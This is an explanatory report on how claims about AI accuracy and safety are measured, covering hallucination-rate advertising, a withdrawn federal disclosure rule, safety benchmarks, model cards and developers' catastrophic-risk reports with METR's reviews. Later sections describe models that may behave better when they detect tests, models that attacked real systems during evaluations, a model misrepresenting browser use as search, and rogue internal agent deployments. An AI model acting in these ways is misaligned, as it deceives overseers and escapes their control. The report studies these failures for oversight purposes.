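Software that writes text is harder to score than Epic's model, which predicts an event that doctors can later confirm or rule out. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells a program that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions from their records. Such programs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false or misleading statements. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

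In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. He said that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had recently announced that it had written more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers.

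Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate, Healthcare Dive reported. It also said the attorney general's announcement "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. The company paid no money but agreed to describe its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understood how far they should rely on the products. No court ruled on the allegation, and the announcement gave no alternative error rate, so the size of any reporting error is unknown.

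The figure depended on choices that a customer couldn't see, including the unit of measurement. If the rate means fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. If it means fewer than one per 100,000 statements, and each summary contains 20 statements, the limit rises to 1,080.

The definition of "severe" matters even more. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 400 false statements, of which 40 could have changed a patient's treatment and one would probably have caused serious injury. The severe hallucination rate is 40 per 100,000 under one reasonable definition and 1 per 100,000 under another. Whoever defines the rate must also decide whether to count omissions, such as a missing penicillin allergy, which aren't strictly invented facts but can do as much harm.

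By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors before they could claim a rate below 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could save time by having software pick out suspicious summaries for people to read, but its rate would then omit any errors the software missed.

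The choice of reviewer matters because hallucinations are often plausible. Reviewers have to compare a summary with the full record to notice that the patient never had an operation it mentions. Reviewers who catch half the errors will report half the true rate. Doctors employed by the vendor may also be less willing than the patient's own doctor to call an error severe.

According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company's claims led the four hospitals to give it their patients' data. If so, the advertised accuracy influenced a purchase. But this is a law firm's account of the case, and the hospitals may have tested the product themselves or had other reasons to choose it.

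### What reports of harm can add

Hospitals could in principle learn from each other's accidents. Makers of medical devices, including AI software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a device, must tell the agency when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. These reports can reveal types of failure that no one thought to test for. As with other incident counts, hospitals can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often the device was used.

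Errors by diagnostic software are also unusually hard to notice. A broken pump stops, but a sepsis program that misses a case just produces no alert, and the doctor who later finds the infection has no particular reason to ask why. Wong and colleagues found Michigan's 1,709 missed cases only because they went through every stay, including those without an alert. If a program and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, the hospital may record only the radiologist's mistake.

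*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on health AI, points out that the FDA's device review doesn't cover many of the decision-support tools built into health records. For those tools, hospitals have depended more on what the developer discloses.

### The end of the federal disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Nearly all American hospitals use certified products. A rule that ONC finalised in January 2024 required developers of certified software that included a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool from January 2025. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. According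 to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users also had to be able to read a plain-language description on screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

Sepsis had been one of ONC's main examples. The agency estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove these requirements. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of the information, or that the rule had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its assumption about the value of disclosure had been wrong. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the information. They also complained that the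 rule bound them but not the many other companies selling similar tools.

The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, and a nurse on a night shift probably doesn't read about training data. The lack of public evidence that anyone used the disclosures is a weaker argument, because they had been available for less than a year and hospitals have little reason to publish a record of who opened them. The people most likely to use them are those who choose software, as some commenters told ONC, according to Nonalgorithmic. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the requirements. This shows that the hospitals' main lobby wanted the information, but not that its members had been using it.

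ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. ONC abandoned many of its other proposed cuts but removed both the disclosure and risk management requirements, effective 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers must still comply with anti-discrimination laws, any applicable FDA rules and their contracts. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, but it is unclear whether new transparency requirements will follow, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

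Hospitals can still demand the same 31 items when they buy software, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on them more easily than a small rural hospital.

It is uncertain how much the rule would have helped with a case like Epic's first model. The developer supplies the information, so hospitals would presumably have seen an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But a clear account of the validation would also have mentioned the billing codes, which could have prompted a careful buyer to test the model before trusting it.

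### Testing at the hospital

Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. They recommend that every hospital using the new version of Epic's tool check it locally.

One method is to run the program for a few months with its scores hidden from staff, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Hiding the scores prevents alerts from changing the treatment that later defines a case. The comparison also lets the hospital choose its own threshold. In the study, Emory could catch 60% of cases with a threshold of 37, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share.

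Small hospitals have trouble collecting enough cases to test a program precisely. With 100 cases of sepsis and a measured sensitivity of 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. To reach 100 cases, a hospital needs around 1,400 patients if the sepsis rate is 7.1%, and around 4,500 if it is 2.2%. Reaching 4,500 could take a small hospital more than a year, and the vendor might update the program before the test was over. Similar hospitals could pool their results if they defined sepsis the same way.

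Organisations that already use a program can learn something about its accuracy more easily by recording how often staff overrule it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes pilot records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's decisions not to approve. This isn't quite an error rate, because the reviewers could have been wrong or seen extra documents, and it doesn't count the AI's mistaken approvals.

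## Model cards and safety benchmark scores

A hospital can check a sepsis program against one outcome, but a company choosing a general AI model, perhaps to answer customers or review contracts, can't foresee everything people will ask the model to do. The developer usually provides a model card, a short document that describes the model's uses, performance, limits and risks, along with scores on safety tests. The biggest AI companies publish much longer versions called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

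One of its main scores is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping with the harm. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API, the interface companies use to build the model into their own products, and 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Anthropic also reports how often the model refused acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. It refused none of these in the API test and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

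### From prompts to a percentage

To produce a safety benchmark score, testers write a set of prompts and collect the model's responses. A grader, often another AI model, judges each response, and the developer averages the judgements. Anthropic's prompts for one such test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

Any set of prompts leaves out most of what users do. Tests that use single messages, for example, miss people who lead a model towards harm gradually. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful requests on child safety, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations with a simulated user. On claude.ai, it behaved appropriately throughout all of them. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra monitoring it uses in its products, so real users may receive fewer harmful answers than either test suggests.

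A grader's verdict leaves out most of the detail in a response. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), some graders return only "safe" or "unsafe", while others also name the type of risk. In one case the model refused to give a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's strict grading counted many such responses as failures, even though they discouraged drug use. A reader who sees only a score of 94.67% can't tell whether the failures were responses like these or instructions for a bomb.

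Graders also make mistakes, which matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. A grader catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the 980 safe answers, or about 29. The published score is then about 95.3% instead of the true 98%, so the model appears to fail more than twice as often as it does.

Averaging hides where models fail. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models on a platform made by his own company. Their overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The average score across the models was 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A company that handles personal records needs to know the second figure.

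Fable 5.1's failure rate also depended heavily on the setting. It was 5.33% through the API, about eleven times the 0.47% rate on claude.ai. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that include advice on safety. A company that uses the API writes its own instructions, so its failure rate could be close to either figure or outside the range between them.

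### Risks that developers leave out

Many developers disclose almost nothing about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,181 model cards from July 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had never filled in the template. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, mentioned risks 37,401 times. In a similar collection from 2022, at least 13% of cards had some content about risk. Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are variants of older ones, and that their developers reuse the original model's text.

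The study used the language model GPT-4o to sort the 37,401 mentions into categories. It then compared the results with 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of risks described by researchers, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
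| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Relative to their share of incidents, developers over-report bias and toxic content (44% of mentions against 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% against 24%). They under-report everything else, above all malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Developers also give more attention than researchers do to misinformation, and much less to malicious use, privacy, overreliance and harm to society.

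The gap on malicious use is too large to be a sorting error, but the gap between 10% and 13% on misinformation could be one, since GPT-4o's classifications matched those of human coders for only 83% of the researchers' risks.

Neither comparison shows how large any risk is. The columns give shares, and a share can fall while the risk stays the same. The incidents come from the press and include accidents with warehouse robots, while most of the models on Hugging Face process language. The researchers' column counts how often experts have listed a risk, not how likely or serious it is. The developers' column counts copied text every time it appears, and the 37,401 mentions contain only 2,863 distinct risks.

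A model card can also describe a limitation too vaguely to be useful. A buyer learns nothing from "makes mistakes", but could rule out a model for reading contracts if the card warned that it struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens (word fragments). The biggest developers' cards cover misuse better than the average card on Hugging Face. Anthropic's, for example, includes tests of malicious coding and of influence campaigns run by AI agents.

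### Risks that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks have similar gaps. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of attack prompts. Another 33 searched for new variants of known risks, and only seven looked beyond known risks. In 143 benchmarks, the model responded only to isolated messages. Only 72 benchmarks stated which risks they left out. Of the 210, 198 acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer that didn't affect the score. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

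Their cheapest proposal is for every benchmark to list its exclusions, for example that it covers only English, only single messages and no use of tools. They also want developers to call a score an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, and to add a safety margin, as engineers do, when using it to estimate risk after release. For the estimate itself they suggest:

expected harm = failure rate on the benchmark × how often the situation arises × severity

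The researchers illustrate this with copyright claims against a company whose chatbot runs on GPT-4 Turbo and answers about 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries, or 36,500, are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On a benchmark of such prompts, the model reproduced protected material 0.6% of the time, which would mean 219 infringements a year. If 0.2% of those lead to legal action, the company can expect 0.44 cases a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000.

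The estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. It may be too high because it counts every jailbreak as an attempt to obtain copyrighted text, when far fewer are. It may be too low because it uses the midpoint of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few enormous awards pull the average above that, perhaps to 13 times as much if the awards follow a lognormal distribution. But a company can see these assumptions and replace them with its own figures, which it can't do with a score of 99.4% alone.

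Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That difference matters to a regulator, but not to a school choosing between the models.

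### Whether scores predict failures in use

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain. The most direct test of this comes from OpenAI, which can compare its published scores with what ChatGPT later did. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards. Its prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers followed nine kinds of forbidden content through three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which gave 27 comparisons. Four of them show the range of results:

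| Change of model | Content | Failures in the test | Real failures per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

The test correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 16 of the 27 comparisons. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 22% of the time. Where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the test was right in 7 of 13 comparisons. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where every version had a perfect score, so the test could not register any change.

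The size of a score was also a poor guide to real use. GPT-5.4's failure rates in the test were about 60 to 1,200 times its rates in real use, excluding the two categories with no test failures. Higher rates are expected in the test because the testers chose difficult prompts. But a reader who took the 16.9% failure rate for violent content as the risk in ordinary use would overestimate that risk more than a thousandfold.

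These results are more believable because they reflect badly on OpenAI's own system cards. But they cover only one company and one kind of test, and an AI grader produced the "real" rates. The data exclude ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the two products a corporate buyer is most likely to use.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues propose replaying recent conversations and having the new model write the next response. This method predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 comparisons, and in 12 of the 13 with large changes. Its estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. But it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Its estimates for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous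 model's rates would continue. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need difficult prompts to look for rare and serious failures.

A company with records of its customer conversations could try the same thing before switching models. Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly identified 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

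Buyers can also make a score out of date by customising the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' rates of errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A company that gives its chatbot a friendlier personality could therefore make the developer's scores misleading without noticing.

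### Comparing models and versions

Defenders of standard scores can accept much of this and still find the scores useful. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing between language models. If every model is tested with the same prompts and grader, a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with all of them, so the agency can learn which model did better even if the scores don't show the real failure rate. The paper treats such scores as evidence for comparing models and leaves the agency to establish whether the model is safe in its own service.

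Repeating a test also shows when a new version does worse than an old one. Through the API, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 5.33%, compared with 3.66% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Anthropic traced most of the difference to questions about illegal drugs. In June 2026 Anthropic had found that its new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before, and largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Businesses using the API with their own instructions would not automatically get that correction, so the published regression was a useful warning to them.

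In OpenAI's data, scores got worse in 14 of the 27 comparisons, and the real failure rate rose in nine of those 14. The test caught five of the eight large increases in real failures. Developers have good reason to investigate a worse score, but an unchanged one is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same version of a test. Anthropic updates its tests and warns that older models' results can differ from those in earlier cards, so a buyer should compare scores within one card. Scores from tests that two companies designed separately aren't comparable. A public benchmark avoids this problem, but a model may have been trained on its questions.

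### What buyers read

Little public evidence shows whether buyers consult model cards or safety scores. Rao and colleagues counted model downloads, but people can download a model without reading its card. Without evidence about readers, nobody can say how much these documents mislead them about AI risk, or whether a better card would mislead them less.

Some buyers may see only the developer's conclusion. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", citing new tests in which Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. Those test results are relevant to a company that plans to let the model act on its computers, but one that wants a chatbot for customers would have to look further for failures such as false answers about refunds.

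## Developers' verdicts of very low catastrophic risk

A benchmark score counts failures that testers have seen. The largest AI developers also publish conclusions about disasters that have never happened, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, or a model secretly undermining the company that runs it. Nobody can calculate a rate for these disasters from past cases. Even a long record without one is weak evidence about the next model, which may have new abilities. Developers therefore write risk reports, in which they argue from tests, staff surveys and safeguards to a verdict such as "very low".

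In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company avoids the engineering term "safety case" for these documents because in other fields it implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failure rates, which AI safety doesn't have yet.

### The argument behind a verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

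| Danger | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research and speed up technical progress dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use a model to create new weapons of these kinds | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

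The argument about automated research was the simplest. Anthropic feared that models able to do all the work of AI research would speed up progress so much that they upset the balance of power between countries or escaped human control. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all that work, and concluded that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's tests could barely show the limits of Opus 4.6 any more. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on another set would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The model still failed more than half of the 45 hardest problems in a coding benchmark. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and found steady progress, but it had low confidence in this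 finding. The verdict therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none of them believed that the model met the threshold for concern.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind more often state which level of dangerous capability a model has reached than how likely a catastrophe is. OpenAI's levels are "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can test a claim about capability more easily than a verdict on risk, but a capability claim leaves out how well safeguards work. A model just below a capability threshold may do more harm without safeguards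 than a more capable model with good ones.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In March and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's verdict on automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Most of its objections concerned the survey.

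Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic could have reported the same result whether all 16 put the chance at 1% or at 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

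The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that would have called for stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor faults.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But if a company questions only the people whose answers suggest danger, any change in their answers will make the model look less capable.

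One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing. In its original review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One missing answer out of sixteen hardly changes the evidence, but Anthropic's summary made the result look unanimous.

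METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could be dangerous without fully automating research. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate enormously. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it.

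In Anthropic's favour, replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating all of a company's research, so if the model clearly couldn't do the former, it was even further from doing the latter. The employees also gave specific reasons for their doubts, including that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks. A 40% chance that a model could replace a junior researcher would also be very different from a 40% chance of catastrophe.

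METR agreed with the verdict mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict.

### Right without enough evidence

A verdict is unsupported if the evidence offered for it is too weak to show whether it is right, but it may still state the risk accurately. Anthropic's verdict on automated research was unsupported but, as far as anyone can tell, correct, so it seems to have had little reporting error. People who believed it in February were relying more on Anthropic's judgement than on its evidence.

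Weak evidence matters most for later verdicts. If employees thought one model had a 5% chance of replacing a junior researcher and, a year later, that its successor had a 45% chance, Anthropic's survey would give the same result both times. The company could then keep reporting very low risk while the danger grew. METR was persuaded by months of uneventful public use, but that evidence doesn't exist on the day a model is released, and it never will for a model that a company uses only internally.

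Outside reviews can also arrive late. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a risk assessment for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's conclusion did not apply to that model.

An earlier verdict had much better support. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, found the evidence rigorous enough to support this conclusion. METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points, such as how much could be inferred from the model's written reasoning, but none were serious enough to change the verdict.

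METR's access for the pilot helps explain its confidence. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft critique by a separate internal team, and answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also compared the public report with the full version and found the redactions justified on balance. A draft of METR's review listed 23 problems. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the published review listed 12, including some new ones.

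The pilot report also dealt with a weaker model, Opus 4, and Anthropic could point out that it often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests were no longer hard enough to show such limits clearly. A safety argument that depends on what a developer's models can't do becomes harder to support as the models improve.

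### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers also test whether a model pursues aims they don't want. METR defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result may not hold in real use.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main concern was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened Anthropic's tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. It would have been less confident in the verdict if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

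How much this matters depends partly on how often a model recognises tests. In its February report, Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to identify test scenarios at a "low but nontrivial rate".

A perfect test result can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises most of the tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, it would misbehave in about 20 of them, and its chance of a perfect result would be about one in 600 million. If it recognised 96% of them, only 40 tests could reveal the misbehaviour, and it would pass all 1,000 about 45% of the time. A model that never misbehaves would always pass, so a perfect result would then be only about twice as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one.

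A model that often suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily like the dangerous model in this example. It may consider the possibility without concluding that it is being tested, or it may recognise a test and behave no differently. If it is just as suspicious in real use, its test results may still be representative. But a developer that wants to rely on good results has to show that one of these is true.

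A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) in a letter that September, Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

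According to Casar, the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This matters for any risk report that relies on monitoring to stop a misbehaving model in time. Anthropic said its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar replied that no outsider could judge this without the logs, which Anthropic had not released.

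### METR's assessment of four companies

When outsiders review a developer's own report, the developer still chooses the questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

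Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR used this information, its own tests and public evidence to assess whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act.

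METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. This finding is compatible with a verdict of "very low" catastrophic risk, though it sounds more alarming, because a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is not a catastrophe.

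METR also gained more editorial independence. When it reviewed the section on automated research, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but did not use that right and redacted nothing. In the four-company assessment, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none could block the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

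Any company could have withdrawn without a public announcement before it approved the use of its information. If five companies had joined and one had left after seeing an unfavourable private assessment, the public would have read a report on only the other four. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the rules of the exercise, the public would not have been told.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to note these changes only where it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that companies had removed some interesting details without any note in the report.

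METR openly said that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence influenced both the option to leave silently and how hard METR resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. Its openness is a reason to trust the criticisms it did publish, but the absence of a criticism is weak evidence that a company had no problem.

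### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next general risk report on 14 August 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review but had not, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In September Anthropic was working with METR on an independent review, which Casar's letter describes as covering the three cybersecurity incidents, not the risk report.

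Anthropic published a review by its own model, Mythos 5. The company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and called the section it reviewed largely faithful. It also described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An AI model can search many internal records quickly, but it can't replace an independent reviewer in judging whether the company's models are trustworthy.

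The report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, its new name for the danger of sabotage, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that the recent incidents had made it less certain. Claude's review disclosed that senior people had argued on both sides. Axios reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. By then, AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR had said that the February argument did not account for this kind of partial acceleration.

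Anthropic also corrected one of its February verdicts, and now rates the risk its models posed that month as "low", not "very low". The February report had left out the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The company's filters against biological weapons had not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

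The company then searched the contractors' messages with another Claude model, which flagged 1,197 conversations. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably caused no harm, but it was still a risk, because nobody knew that in February.

By Anthropic's later estimate, the February verdict on known weapons was wrong. METR had not reviewed that section, and probably wouldn't have found the gap by reading the report more closely, because Anthropic had left the platforms out of its analysis. Someone would have had to check whether the filters were running everywhere they should have been. Anthropic concluded from the discovery that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

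Most of this is public only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this disclosure moderately improved his opinion of the company, though he rejected several of its arguments. For example, Anthropic claimed that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests, but he thought it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model really were dangerous. He also thought the Trust should request an outside review next time.

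### Words or numbers

Anthropic doesn't say what probability "very low" represents. On automated research, it wrote that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". The phrase can therefore describe very different risks. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, a probability of one in a million means 10 expected deaths, and one in a hundred means 100,000. Many people would call both very low, and experiments show that readers attach widely different numbers to such phrases.

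Verbal ratings also don't show how much a risk estimate has changed. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview described the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. By August, the company rated the risk from misalignment "low". Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) invites developers who think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it. MIRI, a research institute that expects artificial superintelligence to end in disaster, predicts that their estimates would prove poorly justified. Critics can't easily say where they disagree with a verdict of "very low". If a company instead estimated the risk at "one in 100,000 per year", they could ask how it ruled out one in 1,000.

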